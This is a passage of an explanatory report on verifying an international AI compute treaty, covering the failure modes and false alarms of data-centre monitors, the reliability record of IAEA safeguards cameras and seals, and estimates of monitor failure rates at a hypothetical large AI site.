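# Sensor Failures and False Alarms in the Verification of an AI Compute Treaty

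## What would watch an AI data centre under a treaty, and how can it fail?

An AI compute treaty would limit how states use the computing power, or compute, behind advanced artificial intelligence. Most of that power comes from specialised chips such as graphics processors (GPUs), which companies run by the thousand in data centres. A state that kept to the treaty while its rival cheated could fall behind, so each side would want evidence about the other's data centres. Much of the research proposes collecting this evidence with devices inside the buildings, such as cameras, seals, and sensors on power lines and network cables. These devices break and sometimes raise false alarms, so a treaty needs rules for when its evidence is missing or wrong. The proposals so far mostly leave those rules for later.

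The *monitored state* is the state whose data centres the treaty opens to inspection. The *inspectorate* is the body, or the other treaty party, that installs the monitors and reads their evidence. A *monitor* is any installed device that produces such evidence.

The treaty's exact limits are still undecided. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine a cap on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to build one model, because the size of a training run is a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), lists more detailed rules, under which states would register AI systems during and after training, approve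 each one before deployment, and ban certain uses such as covert influence campaigns. Two proposals from November 2026 address companies rather than states. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide up their compute, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share that goes to research on more capable AI, and their worked example cuts that share from 66% to 20%.

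All of these rules rely on compute because it is easier to count than the alternatives. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity and algorithms have many other uses, whereas AI at the scale they worry about takes thousands of high-end chips running for months. It also helps that few firms make such chips. They build on compute accounting, in which the monitored state declares what its chips did, and the inspectorate checks that the declared work is real and adds up to roughly everything the chips could have done. If it does, too little chip time remains for a large violation, though small ones can go undetected. A secret data centre full of undeclared chips is a separate problem that monitors in declared buildings cannot solve.

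### Where things stood at the end of 2026

No AI compute treaty exists, and no government appears to have announced a pilot of one. The nearest thing is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements, excerpted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also set up a channel for AI incidents. Before the November talks in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control, and have each country warn the other of serious incidents, according to a summary in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims involves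 limiting compute or installing monitors.

The talks produced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent reported it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement contained it. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In November, the US government unilaterally set a threshold for foreign compute. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced GPUs to data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of processing power. This is an export control, and no treaty partner has agreed to inspection.

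The technology is at a similar stage. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first, and Baker and colleagues wrote a year later that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested." Research has picked up since. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But on 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), whose author disclaims expertise, still concluded that the tools were not ready to deploy. If that is right, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until monitors were ready and the data centres could turn back on.

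Of these methods, only human inspection is ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export enforcement to try out remote video inspections and similar checks before a broader agreement needs them.

### The monitors

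Cameras and seals guard physical objects. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, and leave security cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. A seal is a tag or closure that shows damage if someone opens the door or cabinet it secures. Cankaya considers seals and cameras helpful layers but would not rely on either alone to stop a capable state.

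A *network tap* is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design, which would put taps on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap rewrites the parts of a data packet that could hide a message, such as its port numbers and timing. It then computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes with any change to the data and can't feasibly be used to reconstruct them. The inspectorate receives only the hash, and the monitored state keeps the data. The inspectorate can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching originals, which a secure facility checks against the declared work without showing them to the inspectorate.

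If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectorate challenges *k* of them at random, it catches at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance, however much traffic the site handles. But the same challenges would be just as likely to find a bad record if an innocent storage fault had corrupted one in a thousand.

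The tap has not yet been prototyped. It is designed to make smuggling out the results of forbidden computing hard, but it does not detect the computing itself. Other researchers propose to do that by measuring the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of operation. A model fitted only to the permitted work (answering users' requests, and idling) then flagged whatever looked different. Over a test day it caught all 188 scored episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between permitted tasks, with a median delay of three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

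Cankaya adds radio and acoustic sensors, which would listen for signals that could carry data out of the building without a cable, and memory checks, which the draft treats as optional. In a memory check, the monitored state would commit to a hash of a chip's memory contents at a given moment, so that the inspectorate could later compare those contents with the declared work. An alternative to monitoring hardware is to have each AI system prove mathematically what it computed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that such a proof now exists for single replies from a large model, at about 72 times the normal computation per GPU. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback until they mature.

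Nobody has run these monitors in a data centre under a treaty, so the failures in the table are plausible examples rather than recorded events. The exception is the current sensor's false alarm, which Kimpson reproduced in tests.

| Monitor | What it sees | How it fails innocently | What its false alarm looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | People and equipment moving in and out | It loses power, or its storage fills up | A technician takes out a dead server, and it looks like the removal of chips |
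| Seal | Whether someone opened a door, cabinet or device | Heat or rough cleaning cracks it | The seal is broken although the cabinet stayed shut |
| Network tap | Fingerprints of the data crossing a cable | An optical part wears out and the stream of hashes stops | Stored data no longer match their hash because one bit flipped |
| Current sensor | The pattern of current that a kind of work draws | The clamp slips or its calibration drifts | Permitted work that is missing from the reference recording looks forbidden |
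| Radio or acoustic sensor | Signals that could carry data past the taps | It goes dead or loses sensitivity | A faulty power supply gives off noise above the limit |
| Memory check | What a chip's memory holds at a chosen moment | The chip crashes before it answers | A routine software update changes the contents |

To protect the monitored state's secrets, Cankaya's radio and acoustic sensors send the inspectorate nothing except an alarm. A dead sensor therefore looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing suspicious, and only an inspection in person can tell them apart. With a tap that sends hashes all day, the inspectorate would notice if the hashes stopped.

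### Outages, gaps and alarms

An *outage* is a period in which a monitor produces no usable evidence, whatever the cause. For example, the camera over the door of a server hall might lose power for six hours. This may not matter much if a second camera covers the same door, because the inspectorate still knows who went through. Without a second camera or a seal, any movement through the door in those six hours is a *gap*, meaning activity that no working monitor covered.

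Gaps do lasting harm because they break *continuity of knowledge*, the inspectors' term for an unbroken record showing that what they once verified has not changed since. Suppose inspectors count 400 chips in a locked cage in March and seal it. If the seal is intact in September, they can accept the March count. If the seal has failed and nothing else monitored the cage, all 400 chips may still be there, but the inspectors can no longer rely on the March count and have to count again.

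An *anomaly* is an observation that conflicts with what the monitored state declared and has not yet been explained, such as a sensor reading of heavy current on the supply cable of a hall declared idle. A *false alarm* is an alert raised when no rule was broken. If the current turns out to come from engineers testing the cooling fans, the alert was a false alarm, but the inspectorate learns this only afterwards. At first it has only an anomaly, and a real violation would have produced the same reading.

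Kimpson gives an example in which nobody cheats, but the inspectors mistakenly record a reference for only one of the three kinds of activity the operator declared. In Kimpson's test, a monitor whose reference left out idling was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It is a nuisance, but the inspectors at least know that something is wrong.

The opposite error is a *missed detection*, in which a rule is broken and no alert follows. Kimpson produced one with a different setup mistake. The model again learned only one kind of permitted work, but this time the idle recordings helped to set the alarm threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The model scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose far enough to let training through as well. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared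 work, so it appeared to inspectors to be working. They could have caught the fault by testing the monitor on known training, since a working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

A good test has a high *detection probability*, the chance that it raises an alarm when someone has broken a rule, and a low *false-alarm probability*, the chance that it raises one when nobody has. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises both probabilities.

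### Who controls the building

Every monitor in the table depends on the monitored state. The state and companies under its law own the building, supply the electricity and cooling, lay the cables and employ the staff. Cankaya's draft assumes the worst case, in which the government and all its domestic companies collude.

The technical papers mostly do not address this problem. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building well enough to force all traffic through their device, but do not try to solve the guarding. The draft describes some of what guarding would require: constant monitoring of who enters, which devices they handle, the monitors' cabling and the outer perimeter, with occasional inspections of seals and sensors. So a camera has to watch the cable that feeds the tap. If the camera fails, the tap's evidence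 loses some of its value even though the tap still works.

Shared dependence also means that one power cut can stop cameras, taps and sensors together. This is a *common-cause failure*, one event that disables several monitors at once. The host can also cut the power deliberately by opening a circuit breaker. That would be a *staged failure*, an outage or fault caused on purpose and presented as an accident. Switching a monitor off does not hide anything by itself. Cankaya points out that a cheater would have to keep forging plausible hashes, since the inspectorate would notice if they stopped coming. But the inspectorate could not tell from the missing hashes alone why they had stopped.

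A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 AI chips and 1,000 monitors of the kinds in the table makes the quantities easier to follow. Cankaya and colleagues sized their tap for this number of chips, and Baker and colleagues put frontier development at close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The monitor count is an assumed round number. With one monitor per hundred chips, the site could not have a coil on every GPU. A current sensor would have to sit on a cable that feeds many chips, or cover only a sample of them, and Kimpson tested neither arrangement.

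### The central dilemma

According to Cankaya's draft, deterrence weakens if a cheating state knows it can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but false alarms soon cause the agreement to collapse if the inspectorate treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. The draft also notes that inspectors can't tell from a mismatched hash alone whether it came from evasion, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case.

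The draft borrows from cryptography the rule that cheating is deterred when the chance of getting caught, times the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. As a hypothetical example, suppose a violation at the site produces an anomaly 90% of the time. If every such anomaly led to a finding, a penalty slightly larger than the gain (about 1.1 times) would deter cheating. If the monitored state can pass off four anomalies in five as equipment trouble, the chance of a finding drops to 18%, and the penalty has to be more than five times the gain, even though the monitors work as well as before.

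The other half depends on the number of monitors. If each of the 1,000 monitors produced one harmless anomaly a year, the inspectorate would face nearly three a day from this one building. If each led to an accusation, the treaty would probably not survive. Accusations based on ambiguous technical evidence have gone wrong before, and Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken assessment that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction.

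The monitored state can also find malfunctions suspicious. In the part of Cankaya's system that examines the evidence, each side's computers must agree before any result leaves the building. If the inspectorate's computer deliberately gave a wrong answer, it would block a release, and the block itself would leak one bit of secret information. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a tolerable rate of such faults and to treat only a higher rate as suspicious. Such an allowance is a *failure budget*, and it could equally cover broken cameras.

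The draft also calls for thorough testing before deployment, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them, and for an agreed procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a verdict of technical error or malice. It does not specify what the investigation would involve, and it leaves readers the question of which lessons from verifying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would carry over. Nuclear verification is the natural place to start, because inspectors have maintained cameras and seals in other states' plants for decades.

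## How often have nuclear safeguards monitors failed by accident?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest record. This UN-affiliated body checks whether states divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, and it calls these checks *safeguards*. Its inspectors visit the plants to verify the declared material, and between visits they rely on unattended cameras, seals and radiation detectors. At the end of 2019, the agency had 1,425 cameras in use or ready for use at 261 facilities in 37 states, plus 162 other unattended systems, most of which measure radiation (IAEA 2020).

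The published failure rates start at 4.3% in 1986 and fall below 0.1% for the year to June 2025. Reliability has probably improved, but these two rates measure different things. The 1986 rate is for a unit with two film cameras and includes human mistakes. The 2025 rate is for failures per "use", pooled across cameras, seals and radiation detectors of every kind.

### Film cameras

From the early 1970s the agency relied mainly on the Twin Minolta, a unit with two 8 mm film cameras that ran on AA batteries. Gartner and Dawes (1990), in *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)*, report that about 290 facilities had such cameras. A black-and-white film held 7,200 pictures, so at one picture every five minutes it lasted 25 days before an inspector had to change it.

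Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, estimated the reliability of single cameras and of whole camera systems. They assumed a constant hazard, meaning that a working camera's chance of failing at its next picture does not change with age. The chance of surviving *n* pictures is then e^(−*n*/*m*), where *m* is the average number of pictures between failures. They also tried measuring in time, but concluded that the number of pictures taken was more useful. If so, a camera that takes a picture every minute should fail about five times as often as one that takes a picture every five minutes. They also considered how long a broken camera took to repair, since the system depends on the second camera until the first one works again.

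The best-known figure comes from IAEA staff. In *Transition to CCTV Surveillance for Safeguards* (1987), Heaysman, Gaertner and colleagues reported that the Twin Minolta camera had been 95.7% reliable in 1986, "including human failures". They considered this highly reliable and attributed it to years of development and regular maintenance. Their summary does not define the percentage, but it appears to be the share of service periods (the weeks between two inspection visits) in which the unit worked as intended.

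A rough calculation suggests that the human failures mattered. If the unit counted as failed only when both cameras failed, and the cameras failed independently, a 4% failure rate for the unit would mean that each camera failed about 20% of the time. That is hard to believe of a camera its users praised. More likely, many failures disabled both cameras at once, as would happen if an inspector forgot to restart the unit after changing the film.

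Gartner and Dawes rated the same unit higher, with 90% confidence that at least 98% of units would get through a run of 7,000 pictures. They did not say whether they had counted human mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the difference from 95.7% such mistakes explain.

### Video recorders

The IAEA gave up film because manufacturers had stopped making the cameras, not because film was unreliable. The agency had tried television systems since 1976, and Heaysman and colleagues wrote that the systems' reliability still needed work, with the recorder as the most critical part.

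Three replacement designs handled the recorder differently. One had redundant recorders built for surveillance, and another ran a single kind of recorder slowly, taking still pictures. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States designed the third, the Modular Integrated Video System (MIVS). It had one camera and two video recorders that took turns, so if one recorder failed, the other would still save every second picture. The IAEA required that the system never lose two pictures in a row.

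Ten MIVS units ran at the IAEA between April and September 1988 and recorded more than three million pictures. Gartner and Dawes reported that the units never lost surveillance and estimated, at 90% confidence, that MIVS was over 98% reliable for 26,000 pictures, the number a unit would take in 90 days.

That rating is close to what a test with no failures could support. Three million pictures equal about 115 runs of 26,000. If the true success rate were 98% per run, the chance of completing them all without a failure would be 0.98^115, or about 10%. So 98% looks like the lowest rate the test could not rule out, and the actual rate may have been much higher.

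Ten units taking one picture every five minutes would record only about 430,000 pictures in five months, so the test units must have run roughly seven times faster than they would in a plant. Running them faster is reasonable if wear depends on the number of pictures, as Hooper and Kerr's result implies. But five months at headquarters would not reveal faults caused by age, plant conditions, or hurried inspectors. The IAEA began field commissioning tests in December 1988, but Gartner and Dawes gave no failure figures from them.

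*Reliability Analysis of Lhc Modular Integrated System* (Laszlo and Goldman, 1989) analysed trials of ten units at headquarters, apparently the same ones, and found that one recorder had stopped working for a comparatively long time. A camera with only that recorder would have stopped saving pictures, so having two recorders did matter. The paper estimated the reliability of the whole system by resampling (drawing many artificial data sets from the observed one) and used the same method to estimate the effect of such a temporary stoppage.

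Sandia also ran 165 recorders through another ten million pictures to study mechanical wear. Based on these results and on tests under harsh conditions, the IAEA decided to replace each recorder after two years in the field.

This care did not solve the problem for video systems in general. In *Testing New Surveillance Equipment for Safeguards Applications* (1997), Fortakov, Gaertner and colleagues wrote that some approved equipment, "particularly single-channel TV systems", failed often enough to contribute significantly to the agency's surveillance failures. MIVS is a single-channel system, meaning it has one camera, but it may not have been the main cause. The paper gives no failure rate for single-channel systems, so the evidence from the 1990s includes the clearest complaint about reliability but the weakest numbers.

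### Digital cameras

In October 1995 the IAEA adopted a policy of moving to digital cameras. As with MIVS, it planned to field-test them in nuclear facilities before routine use. Fortakov and colleagues aimed for at least 150 unit-months of operation for each of three candidate systems, equivalent to 15 units running for ten months. They also agreed on a single definition of a failure and sorted failures by cause to separate equipment faults from other problems.

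The digital cameras passed testing easily. Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, reported one failure in 170 unit-months, or one per unit every 14 years. An estimate based on a single failure is loose, and the same result would not be surprising if the true average were four years. The IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998 and later installed more than 200.

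Over the following year, cameras began to fail with the same symptoms. They lost their internal settings, and the dates and times on their pictures changed. The designer suspected a timekeeping circuit and released new software in December 1999, but between March and June 2000 cameras with the new software failed in the same way. Engineers could not reproduce the fault with magnetic pulses or electrical disturbances. In August 2000 the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, bombarded a camera with neutrons and saw every symptom.

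Neutrons from the reactors were flipping bits in the cameras' chips, as cosmic rays occasionally do in ordinary computers. The IAEA had not included radiation in its specifications, so the developer had not designed for it, and during 2000 the agency put cameras in places with high neutron doses. Later laboratory tests found that the cameras withstood condensing humidity, temperatures from −40 to 55 °C and one-second power dips, but failed when exposed to neutrons or strong gamma radiation. The US support programme alone spent more than $500,000 on finding and fixing the fault, in addition to funding independent testing.

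Even with help from the designer, the manufacturer and several laboratories, the IAEA took about two years after the first installations to find an innocent explanation for the camera fault. Meanwhile, the cameras were producing pictures with wrong dates, which an inspector would also expect if someone had tampered with the clock. If the agency had needed to decide within a few weeks whether the fault was deliberate, it would have had to do so without knowing the cause.

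The data from the 170 unit-months were accurate, but they covered too few of the conditions the cameras would later face. Pepper and colleagues drew a similar lesson and recommended measuring the environment at each site before installing equipment there.

### What the current figures count

The IAEA reported that in 2019 its digital cameras, unattended monitoring systems, electronic seals and non-destructive assay systems (instruments that measure nuclear material without taking samples) exceeded its target of 99% availability. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives a figure of more than 99.9% for the same four types of equipment between July 2024 and June 2025. In both reports, the IAEA credits redundant and modular designs and preventive maintenance.

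Engineers normally use *availability* for the share of time a device works. The IAEA defines it as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of system uses, so a two-hour camera outage and a two-month outage could each count as one failure. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a use. It might be one measurement during an inspection for a portable detector, and a service period of several months for a camera. If inspectors use portable instruments very often, those uses could raise the average across all equipment.

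A system may also keep working after a part fails. If one of two cameras fails and the other still covers the scene, the system has arguably not failed. Counting only system failures is the right way to measure whether inspectors lost evidence, but it is less useful for estimating how many broken cameras a repair crew should expect.

The table puts the figures side by side. The last column is simple arithmetic from each published figure.

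| Equipment | Reported by | Published figure | What one trial was | Human mistakes | Failures per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-camera film unit, in service in 1986 | Heaysman and colleagues | 95.7% | Probably one service period | Included | 43 |
| Two-camera film unit, rating | Gartner and Dawes | 98% at 90% confidence | 7,000 pictures, about 24 days | Not stated | Up to 20 |
| MIVS, one camera with two recorders | Gartner and Dawes | Over 98% at 90% confidence | 26,000 pictures, about 90 days | Not stated | Fewer than 20 |
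| Digital cameras, field test | Pepper and colleagues | One failure in 170 unit-months | One unit for one month | Not stated | About 6 |
| Four families of equipment, 2019 | IAEA | Over 99% | One system use | Not stated | Fewer than 10 |
| Four families of equipment, 2024–25 | IAEA | Over 99.9% | One system use | Not stated | Fewer than 1 |

The two 98% ratings cover different lengths of time. MIVS had to last almost four times as long as the film unit to earn the same percentage, so over a year it would fail about a quarter as often. The last two rows do not establish a tenfold improvement between 2019 and 2025, because both figures are minimums and the true rate in 2019 may already have been above 99.9%.

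We also learn little about rare disasters from a rate averaged over the whole world. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, inspectors had to verify the nuclear material on the site again. By the end of 2019 they had re-verified about 83% of it, and the rest was in three damaged reactors that they could not reach.

### Power, light and other causes

Besides recorders, radiation and human mistakes, the main weak point was the power supply. The film unit ran on AA batteries, so it didn't need the plant's power. MIVS did, and a power cut would stop it if it outlasted the backup battery, which ran for at least three hours. MIVS also logged any loss of power as a tamper event, in the same category as someone opening the console, so an inspector had to explain even an ordinary blackout.

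The same issue came up at a 2002 workshop at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where IAEA staff and their suppliers discussed requirements for unattended equipment. They wanted batteries that lasted at least three hours, mainly so that the computer collecting the data could shut down properly. The IAEA wanted the shutdown to start as soon as the plant lost power, rather than when the batteries ran low. That protects the stored data, but it means every power cut stops the computer from collecting more unless something else takes over. Current cameras are less vulnerable to power cuts. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes batteries that keep them running for extended periods without outside power.

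The older film cameras also needed about 25 lux, roughly the light of a dim corridor, while MIVS could work with 0.05 lux. With film, a few failed lamps could spoil the evidence even if the camera was working.

### How long before anyone noticed

When the cameras used film, nobody knew that one had stopped until an inspector came to change the film, and the pictures could only be seen after processing. If a camera is equally likely to fail on any day, a failed camera will on average have been off for half the time between film changes when the inspector arrives, or about 12 days. The film carried no dates or times, so it would have been hard to tell when the pictures had stopped.

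MIVS could run for 90 days, which allowed inspectors to visit less often. Its event log stayed in memory until an inspector came and printed it. A review station then listed the missed pictures, the tamper events and any loss of video longer than 15 seconds. Inspectors learned much more precisely what had gone wrong, but because of the longer gaps between visits, a total failure could go unnoticed for up to three months, or 45 days on average.

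Seals can take even longer to check. Fournier describes how inspectors removed the common metal seals and brought them back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compared the markings inside with the originals. Staff checked about 16,000 seals this way each year. Inspectors might notice damage on site, but staff could confirm a seal's identity and condition only after it reached Vienna. The IAEA is now gradually replacing these seals with a type that inspectors can check in place.

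The alternative is for equipment to report its own condition. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO, 1998), by the audit office of the US Congress, describes early IAEA field tests of remote monitoring in Switzerland, South Africa and the United States. By the end of 2019 the IAEA was receiving 1,708 streams of data from 140 facilities in 30 states. Of these, 775 came from surveillance systems, 559 from electronic seals and 374 from other unattended systems. The IAEA says remote transmission allows early detection of any deterioration in a system's performance.

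Saving inspectors' time was at least as important a reason for remote monitoring. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) lists more remote monitoring among the IAEA's responses to the growth of nuclear power, as the agency tries to limit its budget. This may have made it necessary to detect faults early. At the Brookhaven workshop, the IAEA wanted longer intervals between visits, which would require more reliable equipment. Participants called reports on equipment health a "growing concern", and the agency still lacked a standard format for them.

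A health report that a camera has failed is useful to the inspectorate, but it would also be useful to a state that wanted to know when nobody was watching. Workshop participants debated how to stop others from learning whether a device was working. They also discussed requiring 100 days of storage so that equipment could keep its data through a long break in the connection.

With remote reporting, the IAEA discovers failures sooner, but someone still has to travel to the site to repair the equipment. In 2019 the IAEA spent 1,133 working days in the field installing, maintaining and supporting equipment, not counting travel and rest days. When inspectors cannot travel, the equipment has to keep working without repairs. The IAEA credits its cameras, sensors and remote data collection with helping to preserve continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has limited its access to nuclear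 sites.

### What 95.7% would mean for 1,000 monitors

If the hypothetical data centre from the previous section had 1,000 monitors, each as reliable as the Twin Minolta unit in 1986, an average of 43 would fail in each service period. If the failures were independent, the number would usually be between about 30 and 56, and there would practically never be a period without a failure.

There would be about 630 failures a year with a visit every 25 days, and about 175 with a visit every 90 days. In both cases, about 21 monitors would be dark at any time, because 43 fail between visits and each stays dark for half of that period on average.

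Faster discovery would reduce that number even if the monitors failed just as often. If each monitor reported its failure immediately and a technician replaced it within three days, then with the 25-day interval only about five would be out of service at once (43 × 3 ÷ 25). A treaty can therefore improve coverage with either better devices or faster repairs, and faster repairs may be cheaper in one large building than in plants scattered over 37 states.

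The comparison is too generous to the data centre for two reasons. The 95.7% figure is for a unit with two cameras, so single devices of the same quality would fail more often. The comparison also relies on devices failing independently, but the neutron fault affected one camera model at many sites, and one power cut can disable every device in a building.

At the modern figure of 99.9%, by contrast, fewer than one of the 1,000 monitors would fail per round of use. That means at most about four failures a year if a use is a 90-day service period, or twelve if it is a month. The IAEA reached this level with equipment that it had tested and revised over decades, and that it can replace before it wears out. It would be optimistic to expect the same from the first generation of AI monitors.

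### What the record leaves out

The public figures are worldwide totals. They don't include how long the failures lasted, whether a few plants accounted for most of them, how many came from servicing mistakes, or how often a second device covered the scene. The last omission matters most, because without that information readers can't tell how many outages left gaps in monitoring.

The IAEA must know much of this, since in 2019 it introduced software for managing equipment incidents, with a knowledge base of solutions. But safeguards depend on confidentiality. GAO's *New And Better Equipment Being Made Available For International Nuclear Safeguards* (1984) explains that the IAEA sent the results of each inspection only to the inspected country and gave its governing bodies combined results. GAO had no authority to audit the IAEA, and at the time neither the agency nor the United States had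 criteria for judging whether safeguards equipment was adequate.

The published totals also do not separate accidents from sabotage, and cases in which inspectors suspected a state need to be considered separately. If a state disabled a camera and the IAEA took it for a breakdown, the agency would have counted it as an ordinary failure. The accident rate could therefore be somewhat lower than these figures, but the size of the difference cannot be determined from the totals alone.

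## How often would monitors in an AI data centre fail or raise false alarms?

There is no field record for monitors built for an AI treaty, so any estimate has to rely on data from other equipment. If the 1,000 monitors in the hypothetical data centre each run for an average of five years before failing, about 200 will fail each year, or one every 1.8 days. Five years is an assumption, but it is close to how long a GPU in a large AI cluster runs between failures. False alarms could be much more common than breakdowns, and there is less evidence about them.

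No company or government appears to have published failure figures for verification monitors in a working data centre. The closest thing to a trial is Kimpson's test of a current sensor on a single GPU. Baker and colleagues say the field still needs pilot programmes, suitable taps and sensors, and tamper-proof server enclosures.

### How often AI hardware fails

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers, which trained a language model in late 2025. Over 55 days the operators recorded 17 failures, or one for every 4.5 years of GPU operation. Five were faults in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in the same server. Two GPUs dropped off their servers' internal connections, two had memory errors, and two servers could not be reached. Most of the others were problems such as a server slowing down.

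Larger clusters have failed at similar rates per GPU. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. That is about one interruption every three hours, or at most 5.8 GPU-years per interruption. Lablup also cites an estimate by Erben and colleagues that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or one per 5.7 GPU-years. These counts are not quite comparable, since Meta counted interruptions to one training job and Lablup included servers that had only slowed down.

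The failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours from Delta, a university cluster with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs. An H100 had a memory error about once every ten years that its built-in protection could not correct, but it logged an error in the unit that manages memory access about every seven weeks, sometimes because of a mistake in a user's program. The A100s, an older model, logged an NVLink error about every seven months per GPU, while the H100s logged none in 146 days.

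Network equipment seems to fail less often than GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba's data centres, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, or about one failure per link every 146 years. The switches had critical errors or crashes at almost the same rate, 0.051% a month. The links are probably a better guide than GPUs to how often the optical parts of a network tap would fail.

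The software that monitors run also fails. Lablup reproduces a breakdown of failures in ByteDance's clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, in which hardware inside the servers accounted for 56% of failures, software for 28% and optical cables for less than 1%.

### Expected breakdowns at the illustrative site

If failures are independent and equally likely on any day, the expected number of failures per year is the number of monitors divided by the mean time between failures in years. The table gives this number for a mean time of five years, and for mean times a tenth as long and ten times as long. The last column assumes, as in the safeguards comparison, that a technician replaces each failed monitor within three days.

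| Mean time between failures | Failures a year among 1,000 monitors | One failure every | Comparable measured rate | Monitors dark at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | NVLink errors on A100 GPUs in Cui and colleagues (one per 7 months) | 16 |
| 5 years | 200 | 1.8 days | GPU failures in Lablup's cluster (one per 4.5 years) | 1 or 2 |
| 50 years | 20 | 18 days | None this close; Alibaba's links did better (one per 146 years) | Usually none |

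A GPU is a rough stand-in for a camera or a current sensor because it runs hot and does far more work, so simple monitors should last longer. The IAEA's recent equipment has done better than even the 50-year row, though only after decades of improvement. Manufacturers' reliability figures aren't conclusive either. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier studies of memory errors that found real failure rates well above the manufacturers' specifications. Five years therefore seems a reasonable middle value for new equipment, but an inspectorate would be unwise to rule out either of the other rows.

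The yearly total would also vary by chance. With an average of 200, about 95% of years would have between 172 and 228 failures. About 42% of days would have at least one failure. Even without a common cause, two or more monitors would fail on the same day about 38 times a year.

Real failures are unlikely to be spread this evenly. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job, though some of these exclusions were precautions. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found that a single GPU produced 99% of one type of memory error. Suppose 50 of the site's 1,000 monitors caused half of the 200 failures. Each of those 50 would fail twice a year, while the other 950 would each fail about once in nine and a half years. Repeated failures in the same 50 monitors might look like sabotage, but a bad batch or a hot corner of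 the building would also explain them.

The first months would probably be worse than average. Most of Delta's worst memory errors came during the testing phase, before staff had replaced the defective GPUs. Small pilots can also miss problems. On Lablup's cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared when 60 servers worked together, but not in tests with two to four.

### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

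Monitors only collect evidence. To check that the declared work is real, the inspectorate could repeat a sample of it on a computer it trusts and compare the results. Recent tests of this method cover inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, but not training.

The same computation can produce slightly different numbers when it is repeated. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

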